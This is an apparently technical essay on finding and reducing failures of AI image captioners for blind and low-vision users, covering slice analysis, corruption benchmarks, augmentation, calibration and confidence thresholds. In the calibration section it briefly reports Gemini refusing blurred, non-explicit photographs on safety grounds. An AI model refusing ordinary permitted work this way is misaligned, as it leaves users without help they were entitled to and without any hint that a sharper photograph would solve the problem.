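In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people used a program that named objects in their photographs, and tried to spot its mistakes. They could vary the angle, the background and the size of the object in the picture, but they found only half of the errors and did no better when they repeated the task. The program gave only a name, and errors are probably harder to catch in a paragraph from a VLM, where one wrong detail can appear among a dozen true ones.

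Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested such longer descriptions with 15 blind and low-vision people who used them regularly. Participants sometimes got a single description, and sometimes got a summary of where nine descriptions agreed and disagreed, along with one description that included the alternatives, such as a chair that is "red, pink, or magenta". The nine came from three models that each described the picture three times. Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the variations as with a single description. If that figure compares shares of similar sets of claims, they caught at most about a fifth of the unreliable claims with a single description, because 4.9 times that share cannot exceed 100%.

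People who can't see the picture have to judge a caption by whether it makes sense. Chen and colleagues mention that blind readers recognize "accordion" as an error in a description of a kitchen. This check misses plausible errors, such as "peaches" for "pears", which a captioner tends to produce when it falls back on its language prior. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues summarize found that blind users were more likely than sighted evaluators to find a VLM's answers plausible. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) also reports that some blind users treat AI as more authoritative than it is.

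Comparing several models helps only when they make different mistakes. For the twelve-pack of Sprite Zero, a comparison would have shown that the four captions differed, but three of them named Pepsi.

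## Finding rare failures that an average score hides

Suppose a captioner has an average CIDEr score of 120 on 5,000 clean photographs. On mildly degraded copies, the scores of 50 captions fall from 120 to 0 and the other 4,950 stay the same. The total loss is 6,000 points, or 1.2 points per image, so the average falls to 118.8. A tester would report a relative drop of 1% and probably call the captioner robust.

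The average would also be 118.8 if every caption lost 1.2 points, a change no reader would notice. The drop in the average might not stand out from random variation between runs. If the CIDEr of one image varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40, as in the earlier example, the difference between two averages over 5,000 images has a standard error of 0.8 points. Smaller losses are harder to detect than a collapse to zero. A caption with "peaches" instead of "pears" might lose only 40 points, and 50 such captions would lower the average by 0.4.

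If the 50 failures are scattered over all kinds of pictures, the captioner is slightly unreliable everywhere, but if they are all among the 60 pictures of medicine packets, it is too unreliable to use for medicine. A subset of test images that share a property, such as blurred photographs of medicine packets, is called a slice.

### How the mix of photographs changes the average

An overall accuracy depends on how many difficult pictures the test set happens to contain. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, the product test on photographs taken by blind people, GPT-4.1 captioned 98.5% of the photographs without faults correctly and 74.9% of those with faults. If a share w of the photographs has faults, its overall accuracy is

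(1 − w) × 98.5% + w × 74.9%

| Share of photographs with faults | Overall accuracy | Share of all errors that are on faulty photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.3% | 47% |
| 20% | 93.8% | 81% |
| 50% | 86.7% | 94% |
| 61% (the test set itself) | 84.1% | 96% |

When 5% of the photographs are faulty, the captioner's overall accuracy is high, at 97.3%, even though it misidentifies one faulty photograph in four. The two accuracies in the formula are the same in every row, and only the share of faulty photographs changes, so an overall figure means little unless the tester also reports that share.

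Some people also take more faulty photographs than others. Garg and colleagues surveyed blind and low-vision people, some of whom have physical disabilities that make it hard to hold a camera steady. If one user in twenty takes all the faulty photographs, and everyone takes the same number of photographs in total, the average accuracy is still 97.3%, but it is 98.5% for nineteen users and 74.9% for the twentieth. A service that can link test photographs to consenting users should therefore calculate accuracy per user as well as per photograph.

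### When the better model is worse on a slice

GPT-4.1 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the faulty photographs as a whole, but not on every kind of fault. These are the numbers of correct captions:

| Faults | Pictures | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 143 | 112 | 113 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 172 | 164 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 43 | 50 |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 84 | 86 |
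| All others | 538 | 435 | 397 |
| Total | 1,130 | 846 | 810 |

On 75 pictures that were both blurred and rotated, Gemini got 66.7% right and GPT-4.1 got 57.3%. That is too few pictures to justify switching to Gemini, even for a developer whose users mostly send such pictures. The difference is 9.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 15.5 if the two results are treated as independent, so the true difference could be anywhere from 6 points in GPT-4.1's favour to 25 in Gemini's.

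Both models captioned the same pictures, so a paired comparison, which uses only the pictures where exactly one model was right, could be more precise. Gemini must have been right on 7 more of these than GPT-4.1, but the published totals don't include either model's count. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 0 would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, compared with 23% for 16 to 9. Anyone with the marks for each picture could find the actual split in a few minutes.

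The slice is also the most striking of the nine in the published results. Even if two models were equally good, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of nine slices showed a difference significant at the 5% level. A tester would need about 420 pictures in this slice to have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference of 9.3 points, or fewer with a paired comparison.

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that there is no good reason to prefer GPT-4.1 for blurred photographs. In the table's four groups with blur, GPT-4.1 got 411 pictures right and Gemini 413, so GPT-4.1's overall lead comes entirely from the other photographs. In the study's regression, blur also harmed Gemini significantly less than GPT-4.1.

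The 75 pictures are enough to show that GPT-4.1 does badly on this slice. It got 32 of them wrong, or 43%, and the 95% interval of about 32% to 54% is entirely above its 25% error rate on all faulty photographs. A small slice can often show that a captioner fails, even if it is too small to rank two captioners.

### Gains that conceal losses

Mild corruption sometimes raises a model's average score. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the changes behind such gains. Their test, Bench-C, applies 19 corruptions to 13 VLMs at five severity levels. At the mildest level, accuracy was higher than on the clean images in 28 of the 247 combinations of model and corruption.

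Across those 28 cases, 947 wrong answers became right and 851 right answers became wrong. In one case, mild elastic distortion corrected 69 of Falcon2-VLM's 849 answers and spoiled 66. Its average accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, even though 135 answers had changed between right and wrong.

The gains are probably luck. The largest was 1.3 points, when a brightness change corrected 40 of Falcon2-VLM's answers and spoiled 29. Tossing a fair coin 69 times gives a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Random sampling can't explain the changes to individual answers, though, because Sui and colleagues take the option with the highest probability as the answer.

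They also measure damage that doesn't change the answer. Their calibration error is the distance between a model's confidence (the probability of its chosen option) and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. If a model answers correctly with 95% confidence on the clean image and 55% on the corrupted one, accuracy doesn't change but the calibration error rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines this change with the change in uncertainty, and it was negative in all 28 cases. RAS is useful as an early warning, since an answer given with 55% confidence is close to changing. It is a debatable measure of quality, because a model that becomes less sure of a damaged picture is often behaving sensibly, but its RAS falls even when its answer is right.

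Bench-C doesn't measure how common such changes are. Sui and colleagues picked its 849 questions from about 4,000, favouring those on which three small models often changed their answers, so an ordinary set of questions would show fewer changes. They also used only multiple-choice questions, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

A tester can build the same kind of table for captions by having people mark each one as correct, incomplete or false, always judging it against the clean picture. In this invented example, 1,000 photographs have been mildly blurred:

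| | Correct after blur | Incomplete after blur | False after blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 810 | 15 | 25 | 850 |
| Incomplete before | 35 | 60 | 5 | 100 |
| False before | 15 | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 860 | 80 | 60 | 1,000 |

After blur, accuracy rises from 85% to 86%, but the number of false captions also rises, from 50 to 60. The 30 captions that became false after blur are the ones to read first. The same table for two clean runs shows how many captions become false without blur.

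### Slices to define in advance

The most useful slices combine an image fault with a subject where mistakes matter, such as blurred medicine labels, badly framed food packaging or dark photographs of street signs. The tester should list the slices and set a minimum number of pictures for each before looking at any scores. Otherwise, the tester can easily choose a grouping that makes the results look dramatic or harmless.

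If every picture has labels, software can look for combinations of labels that occur often enough and have unusually high error rates. *VISLIX* (2025) lists tools that do this, such as DivExplorer and SliceLine. Eight yes-or-no labels, such as blur, rotation and visible text, give 92 combinations of one, two or three labels. *VISLIX* also notes that structured labels for images are hard to get. The photographs in VizWiz have labels for faults and visible text, but most collections don't.

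Photographs of medication packages should be split into two slices, legible and illegible. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 such photographs from VizWiz, which found that only 46% were legible. For the 122 or so legible ones, the caption should give the name and dose. For the rest, it should state that the label is illegible, and any drug name should count as a failure even if it happens to be correct.

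### Searching for slices nobody listed

Slice discovery searches for groups of failures that nobody thought to list in advance. *HiBug2* (2025) requires the images in a discovered group to share visual features that a person can interpret. Early methods turned each failed image into a vector, clustered the vectors, and had people or a captioning model describe each cluster. According to *HiBug2*, several studies found that the clusters often weren't coherent. In tests of captioners on degraded images, a captioning model that describes the clusters may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Giving the describing model the clean originals avoids most of this problem.

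Newer methods start from written descriptions. AdaVision, one of the tools in the *VISLIX* overview, lets a tester type a description and retrieves matching images to test. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes failure patterns and a vision-language model checks them against regions of the images. That method is for object detection and segmentation, so a tester would have to adapt it to captions.

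Wang and colleagues built *VisMoDAI* for captions of corrupted images. It breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations, and compares these with the human captions. Then it clusters the images by a distance,

distance = 0.9 × (image distance + caption distance) / 2 + 0.1 × error distance

The error distance compares the directions in which two captions deviate from their human captions. Two captions that both call a bathtub a sink deviate in similar directions, which reduces the distance between them.

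In the first case study, a specialist used the tool to examine BLIP-2 on COCO photographs with artificial snow at severity level 4. The error rate for relations, such as "in front of", rose from 58% to 72%. The 58% on clean images suggests that the measure is strict, since it mostly counts a relation as wrong if the human captions don't mention it. Of the six clusters that appeared, the ones for skiing and surfing had high error rates, but the specialist attributed their emphasis on snow to the original scenes and not to the corruption. The largest cluster, labeled "snow fall from ceiling", included many indoor photographs, and in one of them BLIP-2 had mistaken a bathtub for a sink.

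In this cluster, BLIP-2 treated the artificial snow as part of the scene, which is a real finding about the model. But the cluster also reveals a fault in the test, which added snow to indoor pictures such as those of bathrooms. A tester who sees this cluster should remove the indoor pictures from the snow test before changing the captioner.

The second case study used the contrast corruption. From level 2 to level 3, CIDEr fell only from 132.5 to 129.0, but the clusters contained recognisable errors. BLIP-2 called a brown cat white, and for some pictures of food it described the colour of the plate and left out details of the meal. Captions with "green leaves" also counted as errors, but only because the human captions hadn't mentioned the leaves. The specialist attributed the colour errors to excessive contrast. The errors are real, but this explanation is doubtful if Wang and colleagues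 used the standard ImageNet-C program unchanged, because that program reduces contrast.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested how people interpret such clusters and found that different users drew different conclusions from the same cluster. Even when a description fits most pictures in a cluster, the model may not do badly on every picture that fits the description. A cluster is therefore only a hypothesis. To test it, the tester compares the model's error rates on new pictures that match the description and on similar pictures that don't.

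Wang and colleagues also tested their snow cluster by training BLIP-2 on 132 of its images with snow added. CIDEr on 1,000 other snowy images rose from 104.2 to 108.1, but training on 132 images chosen at random raised it to 107.8. A difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 images is too small to mean anything. The cluster helped the specialist see what was going wrong, but there is little evidence that its images were more useful for training than randomly chosen ones.

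Clustering also misses the failures that are hardest to find. The algorithm in *VisMoDAI* leaves isolated images out of every cluster, and Wang and colleagues present this as a way to filter out unrepresentative errors. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 pictures will be among the cases left out, so the tester should read the worst of those as well.

### The worst slice, the worst 1% and the harm

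Alongside the average, a report should give the result for the worst slice and the number of pictures in it. The number matters because small slices produce extreme results by chance. If a captioner has a true error rate of 10% on everything and is tested on 20 slices of 30 pictures each, there is a 78% chance that the worst slice shows an error rate of at least 20%. To get a fair figure, the tester can identify the worst slice on one half of the pictures and measure its error rate on the other half.

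The mean of the worst 1% can be calculated without dividing the images into slices. On 5,000 images, it is the average of the 50 lowest results (finance uses a similar figure, called expected shortfall). In the example at the start of this section, it would be 0 after the degradation, which reveals the failures much more clearly than the average score of 118.8.

Choosing the 50 worst captions by CIDEr score is a poor way to find failures, because most of them may be accurate captions with unusual wording. It is better to rank the images by how much their scores drop between the clean and degraded versions, then have people read the captions with the 50 largest drops. Picking the worst 50 from a single run also selects captions that scored badly by chance. Captioning those 50 images again shows how many of the failures repeat.

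Neither figure measures the harm a mistake does, which depends on how bad the consequences are and how likely the reader is to believe the caption. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, one respondent's AI tool described green beans as spark plugs, a mistake unlikely to fool anyone holding the beans. Another respondent got medicine names "completely different" from the ones on the packet. One person caught a wrong medicine name only because it was a medicine they had never had. Many respondents would rely mostly on AI for medication labels, even though several of the tools warn against it.

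A tester can quantify this by giving each kind of error a weight. Suppose captioner A makes 40 errors per 1,000 captions, of which 38 are missing flavours and 2 are wrong medicine names, while captioner B makes 60 errors, all missing flavours. B is less accurate, but if a missing flavour has a weight of 1 and a wrong medicine name has a weight of w, A's total is 38 + 2w and B's is 60, so A does more harm whenever w is above 11. Nobody can say exactly how many missing flavours equal one wrong medicine name, but most people would surely say more than 11. The tester can report this break-even weight without claiming to know the exact one. Users should help set the weights before the test, and the report should print the raw counts next to the weighted totals so that others can apply their own weights.

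### How many pictures it takes

If a failure affects a share p of pictures, the chance of seeing none in n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of pictures needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once:

| Failure rate | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If 300 pictures produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of pictures gives the approximate limit. A perfect result on the 122 legible medicine photographs would therefore only show that the error rate is below about 2.5%, which is not very reassuring for medicine.

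Seeing a failure once gives only a rough idea of how common it is. One failure in 3,000 pictures is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 540 and 1 in 120,000. Checkers can also miss failures. If they catch only 80% of them, finding a failure that affects one picture in 1,000 takes about 3,750 pictures instead of 3,000.

Testers can avoid most of this work by collecting pictures specifically for the slice. Suppose that medicine packets make up 2% of the photographs users send, and that the captioner gets one packet in 100 badly wrong. These failures then occur in one photograph in 5,000 overall, so a tester would need a random sample of about 15,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one. With photographs of medicine packets alone, a tester would need only 299 for the same chance. The tester must then reweight the result, as in the earlier table, before quoting an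 overall rate.

Adding corrupted copies of an image to a test set doesn't add new subjects. Bench-C's 80,655 corrupted images all come from the same 849 originals, so they test the effects of corruption much more thoroughly than the handling of rare subjects. If a captioner fails on one unusual kind of inhaler and none of the originals shows it, testing on Bench-C won't reveal that failure.

### False alarms, and decisions that suit an average

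Testing many slices produces false alarms. With the 92 combinations of eight labels, a test at the 5% level would flag four or five slices even if the captioner did equally well on all of them. Dividing 5% by the number of slices gives a stricter threshold that limits false alarms, but the tester then misses real problems in small slices. For an accessibility product, it is usually better to keep the loose threshold, treat every flagged slice as a suspicion, and retest it on new pictures. Checking a false alarm takes a few hundred photographs, whereas a missed error about medicine could harm a user. The loose threshold only makes sense if someone does the retest, because otherwise the developer will spend months on problems that don't exist.

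The average is still the right measure for some decisions. In a photo search service, a bad caption keeps one picture out of the results, and no failure matters much more than another, so the captioner with the best average is the sensible choice. The average is also better than the mean of the worst 1% at detecting a small loss spread over all pictures, for example after a software update, because it uses all 5,000 images instead of 50. A captioner that writes "an object on a surface" for every photograph would make almost no dangerous errors, but its average would show that it is useless.

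## Reducing the failures and testing again

Once a tester knows which pictures a captioner gets wrong, the developer can change the model, change the picture before it reaches the model, or withhold captions that are probably false. Changing the model requires access to its parameters, so a developer who rents a commercial VLM usually has only the other two options.

### Training on degraded images

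The oldest remedy is data augmentation, which here means adding degraded copies of the training images to the training set. Each copy keeps the captions people wrote for the original, so nobody has to write new ones.

Bujimalla, Subedar and Tickoo (2021), in *Data augmentation to improve robustness of image captioning solutions*, tried this against motion blur. Their system had two parts, an object detector and AoANet, which wrote the caption from a vector for each region the detector found. They added blurred pictures to the training of one part, the other, or both. The scores are CIDEr-D:

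| Part trained with added blur | COCO, no added blur | COCO, strongest added blur | VizWiz, blurred when taken | VizWiz, no blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 117.1 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| Detector | 116.6 | 100.2 | 47.0 | 53.3 |
| AoANet | 116.8 | 85.1 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| Both | 117.4 | 105.7 | 48.9 | 54.1 |

Augmenting both parts cut the relative drop under the strongest blur from 59% to 10%, without reducing performance on clean images. Augmenting the detector helped more on COCO, even though its training never included the strongest blur. Without augmentation, the detector found fewer regions as the blur increased, which left AoANet with less information. For heavily blurred pictures of a man feeding a giraffe and of a birthday cake, the original system produced the same caption, "a person is a room with a wooden floor". The augmented system produced "a woman feeding two giraffes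 through a fence" for the first, which gets the person and the number of giraffes wrong but describes the right scene.

The gain on real blur is much smaller. CIDEr-D rose by 1.7 points on about 4,500 VizWiz photographs that crowdworkers had marked as blurred, and by 1.1 points on the sharp ones. Augmenting the detector alone did not improve results on real blur. AoANet had already been trained on blurred VizWiz photographs in this experiment, so it had less to gain. The artificial blur may also be a poor imitation of the blur caused by a shaky hand. Either way, most of the 57-point gain on COCO comes from training and testing with the same blur program.

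In 2023, Yu and colleagues extended AoANet with a second branch. One branch received the original VizWiz photographs and the other received copies with artificial faults. Training minimised the sum

loss = caption loss on originals + caption loss on copies + λ × ‖p(original) − p(copy)‖

The caption losses are high when the model gives the words of the human caption a low probability. The last term is a consistency loss, which rises when the two branches predict different words, and λ sets its weight. The second branch isn't needed after training, so captioning takes no more computation than before.

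CIDEr on the VizWiz test set rose from 60.47 to 62.62, a gain of 2.15 points. Without the consistency loss, the gain was 1.83 points. On the 1,406 hardest validation photographs, which only one or two of the five crowdworkers had captioned, the model gained 2.89 points without that loss and only 0.54 with it. Even the larger gain is doubtful, because BLEU-1 and METEOR fell slightly on the same photographs.

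Training on real photographs helped far more than training on artificial faults. AoANet scored 19.40 on VizWiz after training on COCO alone and 60.47 after training on VizWiz. Part of this 41-point gain comes from learning how VizWiz captions are worded, but a developer with a limited budget should still probably spend it on captioned pictures from users before improving the software that simulates blur.

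### Adding captions to the training text

In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) tried to make VLMs more robust without training them on degraded images. In most VLM training data, the question contains little of the information needed for the answer, so the model has to get it from the image. Ryan and colleagues added a caption of the image to the text of 25% or 50% of the training examples, so that the text and image shared some information. They expected a model trained this way to perform better when either one is damaged. For the general-purpose training on about 984,000 examples, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the captions, although the method's name suggests that each model captions its own training data.

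They tested five models on questions about images with three kinds of noise. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy under noise, and accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in undegraded images. The percentages in the headings are the shares of training examples with an added caption.

| Model size | Noise, 0% | Noise, 25% | Noise, 50% | TextVQA, 0% | TextVQA, 25% | TextVQA, 50% |
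|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | −5.0% | −1.8% | −2.7% | 38.4 | 21.9 | 25.3 |
| 500 million | −5.2% | −4.9% | −9.1% | 34.6 | 31.8 | 28.7 |
| 2 billion | −4.6% | −4.9% | −2.0% | 50.3 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| 4 billion | −0.1% | +5.1% | +0.3% | 51.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| 8 billion | −3.0% | −2.4% | −2.8% | 43.0 | 27.2 | 42.6 |

The accuracy loss under noise shrank in eight of the ten cases, but in four of those by less than one percentage point. With captions in half of the examples, the 500-million-parameter model lost almost twice as much accuracy under noise as before, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 31.7% to 28.9%. The 4-billion-parameter model had the best result in the table, with accuracy 9% higher at the strongest noise level than on clean images. This is strange because noise adds no information, so something else was probably lowering its accuracy on the clean images.

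On TextVQA, two of the models lost more than a third of their accuracy when a quarter of the examples had captions, which is a concern for anyone building an app that reads labels. In a separate experiment on detecting hateful memes, adding captions to every example made performance collapse under corruption.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes only about 16 GPU-hours on H100 chips, plus the compute needed to generate the captions. But Ryan and colleagues didn't test captioning, and there is reason to doubt that the method would help, because the prompt "Describe this image" contains no facts about the picture that a model could fall back on. The method makes more sense for a shop's website, where a product title often accompanies the photograph.

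### Adapting the encoder to compressed images

The adapter that Zhang and colleagues built for compressed images is a retrained version of the VLM's vision encoder. During training, the original encoder processes the uncompressed picture and the new one processes a compressed copy. The loss is the squared distance between their outputs:

loss = ‖new encoder(compressed image, codec, level) − original encoder(original image)‖²

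The language model doesn't need retraining, because the new encoder learns to produce vectors that the language model can already use. Training the encoder requires clean photographs to compress, but no captions. Zhang and colleagues used over 110,000 COCO images, three codecs at four compression levels each, and 100,000 training steps on four A100 GPUs. They represented the codec and compression level as a learned vector, which they added to each patch's position embedding.

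For Qwen2.5-VL-3B and JPEG at qualities 1 to 6, the average gains compare with the average losses as follows:

| Test | Points lost to JPEG | Points regained | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (object questions) | 17.75 | 12.62 | 71% |
| SEEDBench | 19.08 | 12.88 | 68% |
| MMBench | 27.95 | 14.91 | 53% |
| OCRBench (text, out of 1,000) | 339.1 | 52.51 | 15% |

The adapter recovers most of the performance lost on objects but very little of that lost on text, presumably because the compression has erased the letters. A captioner with this adapter might correctly describe a tin of soup but misread the variety.

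Zhang and colleagues also tested the adapter on three codecs that were not in its training data, labelling each one for the encoder as the most similar codec from training. The adapter improved POPE scores for all three, by 2.15 to 3.32 points. For DiffEIC, a diffusion-based codec that they labelled as the quite different MS-ILLM, three of the six benchmark scores fell slightly.

When the adapter was not given the codec and compression level, it still gained 11.86 points on POPE and 11.01 on SEEDBench with JPEG, but it could lower accuracy at higher bitrates. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learns to correct severe damage and then applies the same correction to images that hardly need it. Ordinary uploads are a bigger worry, because the best JPEG quality in the training data was only 6, while many programs save at around 75. A developer could train a new adapter on the qualities that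 users actually send, or read the step sizes from the file header and give lightly compressed files to the original encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested the adapter only on questions, so its effect on captions is still unknown.

Changing the codec helped less than changing the encoder. Tuning a learned codec to preserve the information the VLM's encoder uses raised the POPE score by 0.18 points. The encoder adapter alone raised it by 2.43 points, and the two together raised it by 3.02.

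### Changing what the app uploads

If the user has asked a question, the app can use it to decide which part of the picture should stay sharp. Azizian and Bajić (2026), in *Prompt-Guided Prefiltering for VLM Image Compression*, do this with a small version of CLIP that can run on a phone. It compares the question with square tiles of the picture and gives each a relevance score, with an average of 1. The software then blurs each area with a Gaussian filter of width

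σ = 0.2 × 15^(1 − score)

in pixels. An area with a score of 1 gets a σ of 0.2, which leaves it almost unchanged. With a score of 0, σ is 3 and the fine detail disappears. Smooth areas need few bits, so the compressed file is smaller.

The filter made JPEG files about 28% smaller on average and files from three newer codecs 42% to 47% smaller, and two VLMs answered benchmark questions about as accurately as they did without it. It took 36 milliseconds per image on a laptop. A service could instead keep the file size the same and use the saved bits to compress the label less.

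Most VizWiz photographs came with a spoken question, so an accessibility app could often use this method. It suits plain captioning much less well, and Azizian and Bajić did not test it on that task. A request for a general description doesn't identify any region as more important, so blurring low-scoring tiles could remove things the caption should mention. Even with a question, if the small CLIP model picks the wrong tile, the app blurs the label that the user asked about.

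### Restoring the picture or asking for another

Restoration software tries to undo damage to a picture before the model processes it. Some corrections are low-risk, such as turning a sideways photograph upright, which adds no false detail. This correction should help, since rotation alone lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 98.5% to 89.1% in the test on VizWiz product photographs.

Generative restoration carries the same risk as generative compression, since it can turn a smudged "pears" into a crisp "peaches". Ordinary enhancement can also damage images, and R-Bench includes oversharpening and denoising artefacts among its corruptions.

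A developer should therefore test restoration in the same way as a corruption, by degrading clean photographs of labels, restoring them, and counting the false readings with and without restoration. In use, the service can caption both the restored and unrestored versions and keep a name or number only if it appears in both captions. This doubles the amount of captioning and discards correct readings that only restoration made possible.

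Of the remedies discussed here, only taking another photograph can supply detail missing from the first. In the product test, GPT-4.1 got 25.1% of captions wrong for photographs with faults and 1.5% for those without. Suppose 1,000 users with faulty photographs each take another, and half of the new photographs have no faults (a share chosen for illustration). If the new photographs resemble those in the test, the expected number of wrong captions would fall from 251 to about 133.

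The request has to specify what the user should change. "The label is cut off on the left" is useful to someone who can't see the screen, while "poor image quality" is not. Each attempt takes time, and some products are hard to photograph. After one or two attempts, the app should therefore offer what it can read or connect the user to a person.

### Whether the model's confidence means anything

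An app can withhold a caption when the model's confidence is low, but this works only if the confidence is informative. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the captions it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n answers into M groups by confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

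Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m. If a captioner assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 captions and 811 are correct, all 1,000 fall into one group and the ECE is 95 − 81.1 = 13.9 percentage points.

In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence when they answered questions about corrupted pictures. On ordinary questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every severity level. As the images got worse, accuracy fell but confidence hardly changed, so the calibration error rose. The rise was clear for Gaussian noise but only slight for blur and JPEG. On a harder set of questions, the error rose markedly for all three corruptions.

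In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added moderate noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. An app that withheld only low-confidence answers would still show the second one.

The models sometimes refused to answer, which is reasonable when a picture is unreadable. GPT-4V refused blurred pictures much more often than the other two models and also had the lowest calibration error on them. But Gemini refused eight times because of its safety settings, although none of the pictures was explicit. A user who gets a safety refusal for a blurred photograph of a soup tin won't learn that a sharper photograph would solve the problem.

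These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the two sets had only 36 and 29 pictures, so the exact errors are weak evidence about current models. The test is easy to repeat on a newer model, though someone has to mark the answers by hand, as Borszukovszki and colleagues did with more than 3,700.

Yu and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in the caption instead of asking the model for it. On the hardest photographs, their model with the consistency loss had a 44% lower calibration error than the original AoANet, although its captions scored hardly any better. Both models described a bottle of washing-up liquid as a drink. AoANet called it green tea with a confidence of 0.48, slightly above the 0.47 it gave to a correct caption of a pill bottle, so any threshold that blocked the wrong caption would also have blocked the correct one. The newer model called it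 Mountain Dew with a confidence of 0.31 and gave the pill bottle 0.35, so a threshold of 0.33 would have separated them. These two examples were selected, and a threshold that works on them may fail on other photographs.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold always withholds some correct captions along with the false ones. In this invented example, a captioner has described 1,000 product photographs and people have checked every caption:

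| Confidence | Captions | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 50% to 69% | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Below 50% | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 811 | 189 |

If the app withholds every caption with a confidence below 70%, users miss 200 captions, of which 104 are false and 96 correct. Of the 800 they still get, 85 are false, so the error rate falls from 18.9% to 10.6%. Raising the threshold to 90% would withhold another 60 false captions but also another 240 correct ones, four for each false caption.

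Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a false caption does. Suppose that a correct caption is worth 1, a false one costs w, and a withheld one counts as 0. If p is the probability that the caption is correct, showing it is worthwhile when p − (1 − p)w is above 0, which means when

p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 4 the threshold is 80%, and with w = 99 it is 99%. Many people would choose a weight of at least 99 for medicine names. But confirming that captions above the 99% threshold are 99% correct requires checking about 300 of them and finding no errors, or checking more if some are wrong.

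Good calibration alone isn't enough. A captioner that gave all 1,000 captions a confidence of 81% would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the app would have to show all of them or none. A tester should therefore also count how many wrong and how many correct captions each threshold withholds.

The published results of the product test allow a simple comparison, in which the app ignores confidence and withholds captions according to the photograph's faults. These figures are for GPT-4.1 on all 1,859 pictures:

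| Captions withheld for | Withheld | Errors avoided | Correct captions lost | Error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No photographs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.9% |
| Blurred and rotated photographs | 207 | 80 | 127 | 13.0% |
| All four groups with blur | 592 | 181 | 411 | 9.0% |
| All photographs with faults | 1,130 | 284 | 846 | 1.5% |

Even the first of these rules loses 1.6 correct captions for each error it avoids, because the model captions most of the bad photographs correctly. An app would also need software to detect the faults that crowdworkers labelled here, and that software would make its own mistakes. A confidence score is worth using only if it does better than such a rule on the same photographs.

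An app can often withhold only the uncertain part of a caption. If the model assigns high confidence to "a tin of soup" but not to "low-sodium", the app can name the product and say that the variety is unreadable. This requires a confidence score for each claim, and the tester has to check separately that those scores are calibrated.

### The retest

A retest on the old pictures shows whether the remedy fixed the known failures, but not how the captioner will do on other pictures, because the developer chose the remedy with those failures in mind. Using the same pictures to choose between several versions also inflates the winner's score. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 1 point, the winner's score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The final figures should come from photographs that nobody used to train the captioner,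 choose a version or set a threshold.

**Corruptions left out of training.** A captioner trained on motion blur should also be tested on defocus blur, heavy compression and real photographs. In the 2021 blur study, the score rose by 57 points on artificial blur but by less than 2 on real blur. If the score improves only for the corruptions used in training, the captioner has mainly learned to recognise the output of the programs that generated them. The tester should hold out whole families of corruptions, because a model trained on Gaussian noise has practically seen shot noise too.

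A small loss of accuracy on clean photographs can outweigh a large gain on faulty ones, because most photographs may have no serious fault. Suppose that 10% of photographs are faulty, and that accuracy rises by 8 points on those but falls by 1 point on the rest. The gain adds 0.8 points to the average and the loss takes away 0.9, so overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points.

The tester needs many clean pictures to rule out a small loss of accuracy. If 3% of captions change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, a paired test on 1,000 pictures has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. The ability to read text needs a separate test, because two of the five models that Ryan and colleagues trained became much worse at it while becoming more stable under noise.

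The tester should repeat the slice analysis from the first test, with the same definitions and minimum sizes, and then search for new slices. In an invented example, retraining reduces false captions from 30 to 12 on 300 blurred medicine labels but raises them from 9 to 24 on 300 dark street signs. The total falls from 39 to 36, but people who use the app to find their way get more than twice as many false captions on dark street signs. The developer could add dark signs to the training data and test again, or keep the old model for street signs if the app can reliably detect when an image shows one.

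If the app withholds captions, the developer should count correct, false and withheld captions separately for each slice in the retest. Otherwise, a captioner can appear to improve on medicine labels by describing fewer of them. The developer also has to set the confidence threshold again after every change to the model, including an update by a commercial provider, because 80% confidence from the new version may not mean the same thing as before.
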